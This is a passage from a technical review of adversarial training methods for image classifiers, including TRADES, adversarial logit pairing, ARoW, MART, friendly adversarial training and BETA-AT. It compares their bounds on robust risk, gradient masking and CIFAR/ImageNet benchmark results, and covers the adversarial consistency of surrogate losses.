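A year before TRADES, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, had proposed a similar penalty without deriving it from a bound. Logits are the class scores before the network converts them into probabilities. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) trains on clean and attacked images and adds the squared difference between their logits:

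$$\text{loss on clean and attacked inputs}+\lambda\,\|z(x)-z(x')\|_2^2 .$$

ALP searches for an $x'$ with a high loss on a label, whereas TRADES searches for the $x'$ whose output differs most from the clean output and then penalises that difference. ALP also penalises changes that leave all the predicted probabilities the same, such as adding the same constant to every logit.

Kannan and colleagues reported that adversarial logit pairing reached 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under attacks with a radius of 16/255, compared with 3.9% for their version of adversarial training. Their attacks took at most ten steps and were targeted, each aiming for one particular wrong class. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the released network with up to 1,000 steps. Its accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attacker obtained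 the chosen class 98.6% of the time. The loss surface around test images was often bumpy, so gradient attacks needed more steps but still succeeded. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged this result in correspondence but said their published figures came from other, unreleased networks.

*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea more widely and found no real robustness in two variants that need less computation and use no attacked images. One pairs the logits of random clean images, and its MNIST accuracy dropped from 62.4% under a default PGD attack to 4.1% under one with larger steps and 10,000 restarts. The other penalises large logits, and its accuracy dropped from 70.6% to 5.0%.

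ALP did better in these tests than the ImageNet result suggests. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 16 levels, twice the usual one, a network trained with ALP had 10.7% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 6.7% for adversarial training. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the accuracy of a released ALP network fell from 31.8% to 3.6%, and adding ALP to full adversarial training raised accuracy only from 16.3% to 16.5%. Mosbach and colleagues were not sure that even the remaining gains were real, since ALP might only have made the attack harder to optimise.

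TRADES can fail in the same way despite its derivation. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with settings that differed only in the random seed. At $1/\lambda=3$, one network had 24.4% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack, which is an ordinary gap. Another had 28.7% and 10.4%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced the second network's accuracy to 12.2% on its own, a clear sign of gradient masking.

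The penalty weight $1/\lambda$ strongly affected stability. Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its PGD accuracy exceeded its Square Attack accuracy by at least eight points. On CIFAR-100 with a batch size of 256, all ten runs were unstable at $1/\lambda=1$, seven of ten at 3 and none at 6. On CIFAR-10, one of six runs was unstable at 1 and none at 3 or 6, so the usual setting of $1/\lambda=6$ appears safe there.

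Li and colleagues examined an unstable run in which the network sometimes classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones, which means the training attack had stopped working. When this began, the gradient of the KL term with respect to the weights spiked, while that of the cross-entropy term stayed steady. They suspect that the network learns to defeat the particular attack used in training, because the attack increases the same divergence that the weight updates reduce. This evidence is correlational, but it shows how an inexact inner maximum can undermine the method.

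To detect such failures during training, Li and colleagues monitored the quantity

$$\varepsilon\|\nabla\ell(x')\|_1-(x'-x)\cdot\nabla\ell(x')$$

at the endpoint $x'$ of a PGD attack on validation images, where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss. It is the largest further increase in loss that a linear approximation at $x'$ predicts within the perturbation set, so a large value means that the attack has not converged. Whenever it exceeded a threshold, they added Gaussian noise to the next ten training batches. On the seeds that had produced unstable networks, this raised average AutoAttack accuracy from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as in the stable runs.

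## Do tighter bounds give more robust classifiers?

The TRADES bound counts an input twice if the classifier already misclassifies it and an attack can change the prediction. Several later methods start from bounds that remove some or all of this double counting. One of them, ARoW, produces networks that are slightly more robust than TRADES networks and more accurate on clean images. But the tightness of a bound is a poor predictor of how robust the networks trained with it will be.

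### Counting fewer inputs twice

Let $z(x)$ be a point of the perturbation set where the predicted class differs from $F_\theta(x)$, or $x$ itself if no such point exists. For any number of classes, the robust risk is at most the natural risk plus the probability that an attack can change the prediction:

$$R_{\text{rob}}\le R_{\text{nat}}+\Pr[F_\theta(X)\ne F_\theta(z(X))].$$

Yang and colleagues tightened this bound with a second condition. If $p_y(x)$ is the probability that the network gives to the true class at $x$, then

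$$R_{\text{rob}}\le R_{\text{nat}}+\Pr\big[F_\theta(X)\ne F_\theta(z(X))\ \text{and}\ p_y(z(X))<\tfrac12\big].$$

The natural risk covers all natural errors, so the proof only has to show that the last term covers every boundary error. In a boundary error, the network classifies $x$ correctly, but some allowed change to $x$ alters the prediction. The prediction at $z(x)$ then differs from $F_\theta(x)$, the true class. Some wrong class is therefore more probable than the true class at $z(x)$, and since the two probabilities sum to at most 1, the true class has probability less than 1/2 (ignoring exact ties). Both of the last term's conditions hold, so it counts the input.

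The table shows how often each bound counts an input whose true class is A, when the other classes are B and C.

| Prediction at x | Prediction at z(x) | Probability of A at z(x) | Robust error | Simple bound | ARoW bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | B | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | B | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | A | 0.6 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | A | 0.4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | C | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

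The ARoW bound counts a natural error twice only if the true class still has a probability below 1/2 after the change. With two classes this cannot happen, because changing a wrong prediction makes it right, so the bound equals the robust risk. For the six points with the threshold at −1.2, the simple bound is 4/6, while the ARoW bound and the robust risk are both 2/6.

An expression that equals the robust risk is no easier to minimise than the robust risk itself. Yang and colleagues use it to derive a new training objective, by replacing the counts in the expression with smooth functions.

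### The ARoW objective

ARoW stands for Anti-Robust Weighted Regularization. Its derivation makes four replacements:

- The point $x'$ that PGD finds replaces $z(x)$.
- Cross-entropy with label smoothing replaces the count of natural errors. Label smoothing lowers the target for the true class, here from 1 to 0.82 with ten classes, and gives each other class a target of 0.02. This discourages overconfident probabilities.
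- A multiple of the KL divergence replaces the count of changed predictions, as in TRADES.
- The factor $2(1-p_y(x'))$ replaces the condition $p_y(x')<1/2$. It exceeds 1 whenever the condition holds.

With all constants collected in a single weight $\beta$, the objective is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\mathrm{CE}_{\text{smooth}}\big(p_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_i)\,\|\,p_\theta(x_i')\big)\,\big(1-p_{y_i}(x_i')\big)\Big].$$

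TRADES has the same penalty without the last factor, and its weight $1/\lambda$ corresponds to $\beta$. Yang and colleagues used $\beta=6$ for both methods in their main CIFAR-10 experiments. An input with $p_y(x')=0.2$ has a penalty weight of 4.8 in ARoW, and an input with $p_y(x')=0.9$ has a weight of 0.6, whereas TRADES gives both a weight of 6. At this setting, ARoW regularises every input less than TRADES does, with the largest reduction for the most robust inputs, although Yang and colleagues describe it as putting more regularisation on less robust inputs.

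The extra factor also depends on the network's weights, so it contributes its own gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\big[\mathrm{KL}\,(1-p_y(x'))\big]=(1-p_y(x'))\,\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}-\mathrm{KL}\,\nabla_\theta p_y(x').$$

The last term raises the probability of the true class at the attacked input, which PGD adversarial training does directly. The TRADES penalty doesn't use labels, so ARoW is more than a reweighted TRADES.

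Yang and colleagues concede that their objective is not an upper bound on the robust risk, because it uses the KL divergence, as TRADES does, and this can be almost zero even when the prediction changes. If an attack reverses class probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the ARoW penalty at $\beta=6$ is about 0.002, whereas the corresponding term in the bound is 1. They kept the KL divergence so that their objective would resemble that of TRADES.

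Rescaling the ARoW objective makes it an upper bound on the robust risk again, as it does for TRADES. Without label smoothing, and with logarithms to base 2, the ARoW objective at $\beta=6$ is at least 0.81 on any input with a robust error, provided that the inner search is exact. The corresponding minimum for TRADES was 0.90. Dividing each objective by its minimum on such inputs gives two valid bounds, and neither is always tighter. ARoW's is tighter where the penalty on fairly robust inputs dominates, and TRADES's is tighter where the penalties are close to zero. ARoW's advantage when both bounds counted errors therefore does not carry over to the functions that training minimises.

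### Exact bounds without labels

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Low-Label Regime via Adaptively Weighted Regularization* (Yang, Kong and Kim, 2023), a paper about training with few labelled images, derives two more bounds. Each adds to the natural risk the probability that an attack can change the prediction and a further condition holds. The condition is that the prediction at $z(x)$ is wrong in one bound, and that the prediction at $x$ is right in the other.

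Requiring a wrong prediction at $z(x)$ removes one more case of double counting, shown in the fifth row of the table. All double counting disappears if the prediction at $x$ must be correct, because a boundary error is defined as a correct prediction that can be changed. Yang and colleagues present the resulting expression as an upper bound, but it equals the robust risk for any number of classes.

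These forms suit unlabelled data because, for a given input, the extra condition depends only on the true class probabilities. Those probabilities are unknown, so a separate teacher network estimates them. For example, the overlap $\sum_c p_T(c\,|\,x)\,p_\theta(c\,|\,x)$ between the teacher's and the trained network's probabilities replaces the probability that the prediction at $x$ is right. The algorithm multiplies the KL penalty by a weight built from such estimates and also trains the network to imitate the teacher. With two classes, the extra factor makes the bound tighter than that of TRADES, but in practice it helps only to the extent that the teacher's estimates are accurate.

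### Friendly adversarial training

A bound can also be loose because the attack goes further than necessary. PGD keeps raising the loss after the network has misclassified the input, although the error count for that input cannot exceed 1. In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) proposed friendly adversarial training, which instead looks for a misclassified point with a low loss. If the perturbation set contains no misclassified point, the method still uses the point with the highest loss.

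Let $\ell^*$ be the loss at the chosen point, plus a small constant $\rho$ if that point is misclassified. For any loss that is never below the error count, their theorem gives

$$R_{\text{rob}}\le\mathbb{E}[\ell(X)]+\mathbb{E}[\ell^*(X)].$$

The proof bounds the natural risk by the clean loss and then replaces the boundary risk with the whole robust risk, so it counts natural errors twice. In fact, $\mathbb{E}[\ell^*]$ is an upper bound without the clean loss, because $\ell^*$ is at least 1 on every input with a robust error. For the six points with the hinge loss and $\rho$ close to 0, the values are:

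| Threshold | Robust risk | Friendly loss alone | Min-max objective | Clean plus friendly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.40 |
| −1.2 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The friendly loss alone is by far the tightest bound, and the basic algorithm minimises it. In practice, the algorithm runs PGD until the network misclassifies the input, then continues for $\tau$ more steps. Setting $\tau=0$ stops PGD at the first misclassification and comes closest to the tight bound. A large enough $\tau$ recovers ordinary PGD adversarial training.

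In experiments with CIFAR-10, the tightest bound ($\tau=0$) gave the highest clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy than $\tau=1$. Beyond $\tau=2$, robust accuracy stopped improving while clean accuracy kept falling.

The main benefit was higher clean accuracy. Stopping PGD early in TRADES at the usual radius raised it from 84.92% to 86.60%, while accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 56.61% to 55.98%. Early stopping also allowed training with larger perturbations, at which ordinary adversarial training failed. Doubling the training radius to 16/255 raised accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 from 46.13% to 49.86%, but lowered clean accuracy by 2.3 points. These tests used PGD and related gradient attacks because AutoAttack was not yet the standard.

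### Which inputs should have the largest penalty?

Before ARoW, MART (Misclassification Aware Adversarial Training, 2020) multiplied the KL penalty by a weight that depends on the input. Its weight, $1-p_y(x)$, is largest for inputs that the network misclassifies without any attack. Yang and colleagues derived Confidence Weighted regularization (CoW), which uses the opposite weight, $p_y(x)$.

Their bound for CoW starts from the exact expression for the boundary risk, which requires the prediction at $x$ to be correct. They replace this condition with $2p_y(x)$, on the grounds that a correct prediction has a probability above 1/2. This need not hold with three or more classes. If the clean probabilities are (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the first class is the true one and an attack can change the prediction, the input has a robust error of 1, but the supposed upper bound is only 0.8. Replacing the factor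 2 with the number of classes $C$ repairs the proof, since the highest of $C$ probabilities is at least $1/C$. The algorithm stays the same, because the user tunes the penalty weight anyway.

For three typical inputs, the factors multiplying the KL penalty are:

| Input | True-class probability, clean | True-class probability, attacked | TRADES | ARoW | CoW | MART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
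| Correct but easy to fool | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Misclassified when clean | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Only the input in the middle row adds to the boundary risk. ARoW and CoW give it a large penalty weight, while MART gives it a small one. But ARoW and CoW compute the classification loss on the clean input, whereas MART computes it on the attacked input and adds a term that lowers the probability of the strongest wrong class, so fragile inputs still get some protection despite their low penalty weight.

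Helper-based adversarial training (HAT), by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, keeps the TRADES penalty and adds a helper example at $x+2(x'-x)$, twice as far from the original as the attacked input. The network learns to give the helper the label that an ordinarily trained network predicts at $x'$. The helper is meant to stop the decision boundary from moving further from the data than robustness requires.

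GAIR-AT (Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training) has no KL penalty. It reweights the loss in PGD adversarial training according to the number of steps $\kappa$, out of at most $T$, that PGD needs to fool the network:

$$w=\tfrac12\big(1+\tanh(5-10\,\kappa/T)\big).$$

An input has a weight of nearly 1 if the network misclassifies it at once, 0.5 if PGD takes half its steps to get it misclassified, and about 0.00005 if PGD fails until the last step. An input in the last case has practically no influence on training.

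### A comparison under nearly equal conditions

Yang and colleagues trained a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with each of six methods and attacked the trained networks with a perturbation size of 8/255. All results are averages over three random seeds, with standard errors of at most 0.14 points under AutoAttack.

| Method | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARoW | 87.65% | 58.38% | 55.15% |
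| HAT | 86.98% | 56.81% | 54.63% |
| TRADES | 85.86% | 56.79% | 54.31% |
| PGD adversarial training | 87.02% | 57.50% | 53.98% |
| MART | 83.17% | 57.84% | 51.84% |
| GAIR-AT | 85.44% | 67.27% | 46.41% |

ARoW has the highest accuracy both on clean images, where it leads TRADES by 1.8 points, and under AutoAttack, where it leads by 0.8. PGD adversarial training, which has no separate penalty, comes within 0.3 points of TRADES under AutoAttack and is more accurate on clean images. The 9-point gap between the original networks of 2017 and 2019 therefore almost disappears when the methods use the same training settings.

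The conditions are not quite equal, because MART used its own weight decay after doing poorly with the common one. Yang and colleagues also chose the final version of each network by its accuracy under ten-step PGD on the test images. This probably makes all the figures slightly optimistic, and it can favour epochs in which PGD happens to work badly.

Comparing the methods at a single penalty weight each could also favour ARoW, so Yang and colleagues varied the weight on a smaller ResNet-18. TRADES reached 82.41% clean and 49.63% robust accuracy. At $\beta=5$, ARoW reached 85.30% and 49.66%, a gain of 2.9 points in clean accuracy at nearly the same robust accuracy. At $\beta=10$, it reached 82.53% and 51.33%, a gain of 1.7 points in robust accuracy at nearly the same clean accuracy.

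On CIFAR-100, ARoW again ranked first under AutoAttack, with 30.42%, but MART came second with 29.68%, ahead of HAT and TRADES. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, ARoW's lead of 0.3 points over HAT is within the noise. With a WideResNet trained on 500,000 additional images, ARoW did not beat HAT under AutoAttack, scoring 60.91% against 60.96%.

### Why GAIR-AT and MART look stronger under PGD

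GAIR-AT ranks first under PGD and last under AutoAttack. Separate results for the attacks in AutoAttack show where the difference comes from. One of these attacks, APGD, is AutoAttack's version of PGD. The DLR (difference of logits ratio) loss compares the scores directly, so rescaling them does not change it.

| Method | 20-step PGD | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
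| GAIR-AT | 67.27% | 63.14% | 46.48% | 55.19% |
| MART | 57.84% | 56.30% | 51.87% | 58.59% |
| ARoW | 58.38% | 56.07% | 55.17% | 63.50% |

Square Attack, which uses no gradients, is stronger against GAIR-AT than APGD with cross-entropy. Li and colleagues found the same sign of gradient masking in unstable TRADES runs. Yang and colleagues suggest that the cross-entropy gradient is almost zero at many inputs, so PGD hardly moves away from the clean image. GAIR-AT's weights may encourage this because they depend on how quickly the training attack succeeds. A network that makes PGD fail can therefore remove almost all of the loss on an input without becoming robust there.

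Yang and colleagues diagnose masking in MART too, but the evidence is weaker. Square Attack does not beat APGD with cross-entropy. Accuracy drops to between 51% and 52% under APGD with the DLR loss and under FAB, the other gradient-based attack in AutoAttack. Gradient-based attacks can therefore still find many of the adversarial inputs that APGD with cross-entropy misses.

### Label smoothing and weight averaging

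ARoW used label smoothing in the main comparison and TRADES did not. Yang and colleagues therefore trained both with and without it.

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 85.86% | 54.31% |
| TRADES with label smoothing | 86.33% | 54.66% |
| ARoW without label smoothing | 86.83% | 55.01% |
| ARoW | 87.65% | 55.15% |

When both methods use label smoothing, ARoW's lead in robust accuracy shrinks from 0.84 to 0.49 points. They also use the same weight $\beta$, so their objectives differ only in the factor $1-p_y(x')$, which makes this comparison the clearest evidence that the factor itself helps.

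The lead also depends on weight averaging. All six networks in the main comparison used the average of the weights that training had passed through after epoch 50, a technique that counteracts robust overfitting. In a separate comparison, Yang and colleagues measured these accuracies under AutoAttack:

| Method | Without averaging | With averaging | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 51.35% | 53.98% | +2.63 |
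| ARoW | 52.95% | 55.21% | +2.26 |
| HAT | 53.38% | 54.63% | +1.25 |
| TRADES | 53.16% | 54.31% | +1.15 |
| MART | 50.95% | 48.94% | −2.01 |

Without averaging, ARoW is slightly less robust than TRADES and HAT, although its clean accuracy is 2.1 points higher than TRADES's. Yang and colleagues believe that the changing weights on the penalty make the averaged networks more diverse, which would make averaging more effective. But PGD adversarial training has no such weights and gains even more from averaging. Robust overfitting could explain both gains, if it affects these two methods more than it affects TRADES.

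### Which inputs become robust?

If ARoW works by directing the penalty to fragile inputs, its gains should be concentrated on those inputs. Yang and colleagues divided the test images into four groups by the probability that a PGD-trained network assigned to the true class under attack. They counted how many images in each group were still classified correctly under ten-step PGD.

| Probability of the true class | Robust under TRADES | Robust under ARoW | Gain |
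|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 317 | 357 | +40 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 945 | 1,008 | +63 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 969 | 1,027 | +58 |
| Above 0.7 | 3,524 | 3,529 | +5 |

Nearly all the gains fall outside the most robust group, as expected from the weighting. But most images in that group are probably robust under either method, which leaves little room for improvement, so almost any better method would show a similar pattern. In a comparison with MART under AutoAttack, ARoW gained 136 images in the group from 0.3 to 0.5 and lost two in the least robust group.

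The results by class also fit the weighting, though not perfectly. On cats, the hardest class for TRADES, ARoW raised clean accuracy from 65.9% to 75.1% and accuracy under PGD from 26.1% to 30.2%. On frogs, accuracy under PGD fell from 67.8% to 63.6%.

### Tightness or reweighting?

CoW tests tightness directly because its weight comes from the exact expression for the robust risk, whereas the ARoW bound still counts some inputs twice when there are more than two classes. The CoW network kept 54.79% accuracy under APGD with the DLR loss, so its accuracy under all of AutoAttack should be no higher. That is below ARoW's 55.15% and about the same as TRADES with label smoothing, but CoW had the highest clean accuracy of all these networks, at 88.53%. A different penalty weight might have traded some of that clean accuracy for robustness, but these results give no evidence that the exact expression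 made the network more robust.

More recent work weakens the link further. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studthe effect of "boundary samples", training images that the network classifies correctly but misclassifies under an attack with one tenth of the usual radius. Reducing the perturbations of these images to a tenth, or to zero, barely changed the final robustness of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and small perturbations on them improved clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbations of all the other correctly classified images made the network much less robust.

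This is hard to reconcile with the idea that fragile inputs deserve the most attention, since ARoW gives such images some of its largest weights. But the two experiments do not contradict each other outright, because Wang and colleagues changed the size of the perturbation rather than the weight of a penalty, and the images that ARoW emphasises include many that only a full-sized attack can fool.

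Their method, RAAT (Robust Alignment Adversarial Training), uses smaller perturbations for boundary samples and adds a consistency penalty. It makes two randomly altered copies of each image, such as different crops, and attacks both. The penalty measures how far the network's output on a blend of the attacked copies is from the same blend of its outputs on the unattacked copies. For a linear function, this difference is small when the perturbations are small, so the penalty resembles the local linearity penalties of Qin and colleagues.

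RAAT starts from a looser bound than ARoW does with two classes. For a boundary sample, the attack with the smaller radius succeeds by definition, so the error count is 1 at either radius. Wang and colleagues' full risk is therefore the robust risk plus a non-negative count of inconsistent outputs. The smaller radius matters only when a surrogate loss replaces the error count, because training then uses a less extreme point, much as in friendly adversarial training.

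They retrained the older methods with the same code, again over three runs. RAAT++ is a version that uses MART's classification loss.

| Method | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WideResNet-28-10, clean | WideResNet-28-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 82.92% | 46.74% | 87.49% | 50.96% |
| TRADES | 79.67% | 47.62% | 85.35% | 51.88% |
| MART | 77.93% | 46.70% | 82.78% | 50.89% |
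| RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% | 87.54% | 51.76% |
| RAAT++ | 79.70% | 47.50% | 82.80% | 52.10% |

RAAT's accuracy under AutoAttack is 0.3 points higher than that of TRADES on the smaller network and 0.1 points lower on the larger one. These differences are within the variation between runs. RAAT's clean accuracy is 4.0 points higher on the smaller network and 2.2 on the larger one.

Two methods from 2025 also aim for a better balance between clean and robust accuracy, and as Wang and colleagues describe them, neither depends on a tighter bound. RPAT encourages the network's output to change smoothly as the perturbation grows, and reached 50.75% under AutoAttack with a variant of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. A version of RAAT built on the code of the earlier method ReBAT reached 51.65%. PIAT blends the network's weights from successive epochs. On CIFAR-100 it was slightly more robust than RAAT, with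 26.09% against 25.65%, but 2.5 points less accurate on clean images. Some figures for competing methods come from their original papers, so training settings may account for part of these differences.

Reweighting explains ARoW's gain better than tightness does, because ARoW still leads TRADES with label smoothing by half a point when the two differ only in the weighting factor. But reweighting does not always help, as GAIR-AT shows, and the best weight is still uncertain. Yang and colleagues take CoW's lead over MART as evidence that MART's weight is the wrong way round, but the two methods also differ in classification loss, label smoothing and weight decay. Training MART with CoW's weight and no other change would test that claim.

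## Does a low surrogate loss guarantee a low robust risk?

The average of the exact worst-case cross-entropy, computed with base-2 logarithms, is an upper bound on the robust risk. However, PGD may miss the worst case, so the loss measured during training need not bound the robust risk. Also, if even the best classifier has a high worst-case loss, the bound is uninformative, and minimising the loss may leave the robust risk far above its own minimum.

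### Maximising cross-entropy can miss an error

In the earlier one-dimensional example at $\varepsilon=1$, PGD often stopped at a loss of 0.27 instead of the true maximum of 1.9. With two classes and base-2 logarithms, a loss of 1.9 means an error, but this robust error would add only 0.27 to the training objective, an underestimate that certified training avoids.

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that a perfect search would not be enough, because the point with the highest cross-entropy may not be an error. Suppose that the first of three classes is the true one and that the attacker can choose between two perturbations:

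| Class probabilities | Prediction | Loss, natural logarithm | Loss, base 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | correct | 0.92 | 1.32 |
| (0.49, 0.51, 0) | wrong | 0.71 | 1.03 |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses the first perturbation and reports no error. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class, whereas the prediction also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. With $K$ classes, the true-class probability is at least $1/K$ when the prediction is correct and at most $1/2$ when it is wrong. For ten classes, a natural-log loss between 0.69 and 2.30 can therefore occur with either a correct or a wrong prediction. For two classes this range is empty, and the perturbation with the highest loss causes an error whenever any allowed perturbation does.

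The mismatch can occur even in a linear classifier. Robey and colleagues consider one with scores $(-x_2,\,-x_1,\,x_1)$ and perturb the input $(0,-1)$, which belongs to the first class, within an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.8. Increasing $x_2$ lowers the true class's score, and changing $x_1$ raises one wrong class's score while lowering the other's.

| Attacker's objective | Perturbed input | Scores | Prediction | Loss, base 2 |
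|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest cross-entropy | (0, −0.2) | (0.2, 0, 0) | correct | 1.40 |
| Highest wrong score relative to the true one | (0.57, −0.43) | (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) | wrong | 1.33 |

The cross-entropy attacker uses its whole budget to lower the true class's score, which reduces that class's margin over both wrong classes. The other attacker uses half of the squared budget to raise the score of a single wrong class, and succeeds.

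The inequality $R_{\text{rob}}(\theta)\le\rho(\theta)$ still holds when the inner maximisation uses a surrogate, because the exact maximum is at least as large as the loss at every allowed point, including any point where the classifier errs. In both examples the base-2 maximum exceeds 1, so the objective includes the robust error even though the point that attains the maximum is classified correctly. Robey and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that using a surrogate in the inner maximisation voids all guarantees about robustness.

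They also write that the maximum loss can be arbitrarily large while the point found by the maximisation is classified correctly. For cross-entropy, this requires arbitrarily many classes, because the loss at a correctly classified point is at most $\log_2 K$ with $K$ classes, which is about 3.3 for ten classes and about 10 for a thousand.

The argument does show that testing a network with a cross-entropy attack can undercount its errors, even if the search is perfect. Training may also update the weights using a correctly classified point instead of a misclassified one nearby. The objective is then a looser bound than it needs to be.

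### Giving the attacker a different objective

Standard adversarial training is a zero-sum game, in which the attacker maximises the same loss that the defender minimises. Robey and colleagues give the attacker the difference between a wrong score and the true one:

$$M_j(x')=f_j(x')-f_y(x'),\qquad (j^*,x^*)=\arg\max_{j\ne y,\;x'\in B(x,\varepsilon)}M_j(x').$$

If the largest difference is positive, the model misclassifies $x^*$. If it is negative, the perturbation set contains no errors. The attacker's problem is therefore equivalent to searching for an error, but the scores have useful gradients, unlike the error count. The defender still minimises cross-entropy, now at $x^*$.

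If the search is exact, the new objective is an upper bound on the robust risk, because $x^*$ is misclassified whenever the perturbation set contains a misclassified point. It is also never larger than the min-max objective, which is a maximum over points that include $x^*$. In the linear example, the new objective is 1.33 and the min-max objective is 1.40. Friendly adversarial training takes the same idea further by searching for the misclassified point with the lowest loss.

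The equivalence does not cover a search that stops before reaching the maximum. In a neural network the score differences are as non-concave as the cross-entropy, so gradient ascent can miss their maximum too. The new formulation corrects the attacker's objective but does not make the search more reliable.

Robey and colleagues' attack, BETA (Best Targeted Attack), runs one gradient search for each wrong class and keeps the point with the largest score difference. BETA-AT trains on the points BETA finds. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested two versions of each, one chosen by early stopping on held-out images ("best") and one from the end of training ("last"). All accuracies are at a radius of 8/255.

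| Training method | Clean, best | 40-step PGD, best | 40-step PGD, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 45.91% | 39.45% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64% | 47.76% | 42.92% | 43.34% | 41.33% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.80% | 48.41% | 41.55% | 45.00% | 42.90% |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 85.37% | 45.22% | 45.00% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 82.11% | 49.20% | 48.70% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

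With ten steps and early stopping, BETA-AT and PGD adversarial training are equally robust under APGD, and BETA-AT is 1.7 points more accurate on clean images. BETA-AT has a clear advantage at the end of training, when it has lost almost none of its robustness. Robey and colleagues infer that the wrong attack objective causes robust overfitting.

The experiment does not establish that inference. On CIFAR-10, ten steps of BETA take about 90 gradient computations per image, while ten steps of PGD take ten, and PGD training in the comparison used at most 20 steps. More search, rather than a better objective, could explain part of the difference. The size of the decline is also uncertain, because APGD, normally the stronger attack, found fewer errors than 40-step PGD in the last PGD-trained network.

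The evidence is better for using BETA to test models. On nine of the most robust models from RobustBench, BETA with 30 steps gave accuracies 0.03 to 0.17 points above AutoAttack's and ran about five times faster. But a targeted version of APGD with the same number of steps found at least as many errors as BETA on all nine. That attack also compares scores instead of maximising cross-entropy, so standard evaluation already included the better objective.

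### A minimised loss with the worst possible robust risk

Suppose now that the attacker always finds the exact worst case, and the defender has unlimited data and may use any score function. A surrogate loss is adversarially consistent if, whenever the average worst-case loss of a sequence of score functions approaches its lowest possible value, their robust risk also approaches its lowest possible value.

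Without an attacker, a convex loss of the margin is consistent exactly when it is differentiable at zero with a negative slope, as the hinge and logistic losses are, and the $\psi$-transform gives the rate. Meunier and colleagues showed with a counterexample that no convex loss is consistent under attack. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, adapted the counterexample, which also works in the following form.

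Let the two classes be equally likely and spread evenly over the same ball of radius $\varepsilon$. The input then carries no information about the label, so no classifier has a risk below 1/2, and a constant prediction has a robust risk of exactly 1/2. Now consider the score

$$f_n(x)=\begin{cases}+1/n & \text{at the centre of the ball,}\\ -1/n & \text{everywhere else.}\end{cases}$$

The attacker can place any input either at the centre or off it. Positive examples therefore score $-1/n$ and negative ones $+1/n$, so every prediction is wrong and the robust risk is 1.

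The worst-case hinge loss is $1+1/n$ on every example. As $n$ grows, this loss approaches 1, the lowest value that any score function can reach here, while the robust risk stays at 1, twice the best possible value. The upper bound remains valid because $1+1/n$ is above 1, but it cannot distinguish this classifier from a constant one.

Convexity causes the failure. For any convex loss $\varphi$ of the margin,

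$$\tfrac12\varphi(\alpha)+\tfrac12\varphi(-\alpha)\ge\varphi(0),$$

so where the label is a coin flip, a score of zero is optimal. Near zero, the sign of the score hardly affects the loss but decides the prediction. Without an attacker this is harmless, because either prediction on a coin flip is wrong half the time. Under attack, a classifier whose sign varies between nearby points can be wrong every time.

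### Losses that keep scores away from zero

Frank and Niles-Weed proved that this is the only obstacle. For two classes and a continuous, non-increasing, non-negative loss that tends to 0 at large margins, the loss is adversarially consistent if and only if

$$\inf_\alpha\Big\{\tfrac12\varphi(\alpha)+\tfrac12\varphi(-\alpha)\Big\}<\varphi(0).$$

The condition means that on a coin flip some definite score beats a score of zero. One loss that satisfies it is the $\rho$-margin loss, where $\rho$ is now a chosen margin:

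$$\varphi_\rho(\alpha)=\min\{1,\max\{1-\alpha/\rho,\,0\}\}.$$

The $\rho$-margin loss equals 1 for negative margins and falls linearly to 0 at a margin of $\rho$. When both labels are equally likely, a score of $\rho$ or $-\rho$ has an average loss of 1/2, and a score of zero has a loss of 1. In the counterexample, $f_n$ has a $\rho$-margin loss of 1 for every $n$, while a constant score of $-\rho$ has a loss of 1/2, so minimising this loss excludes $f_n$.

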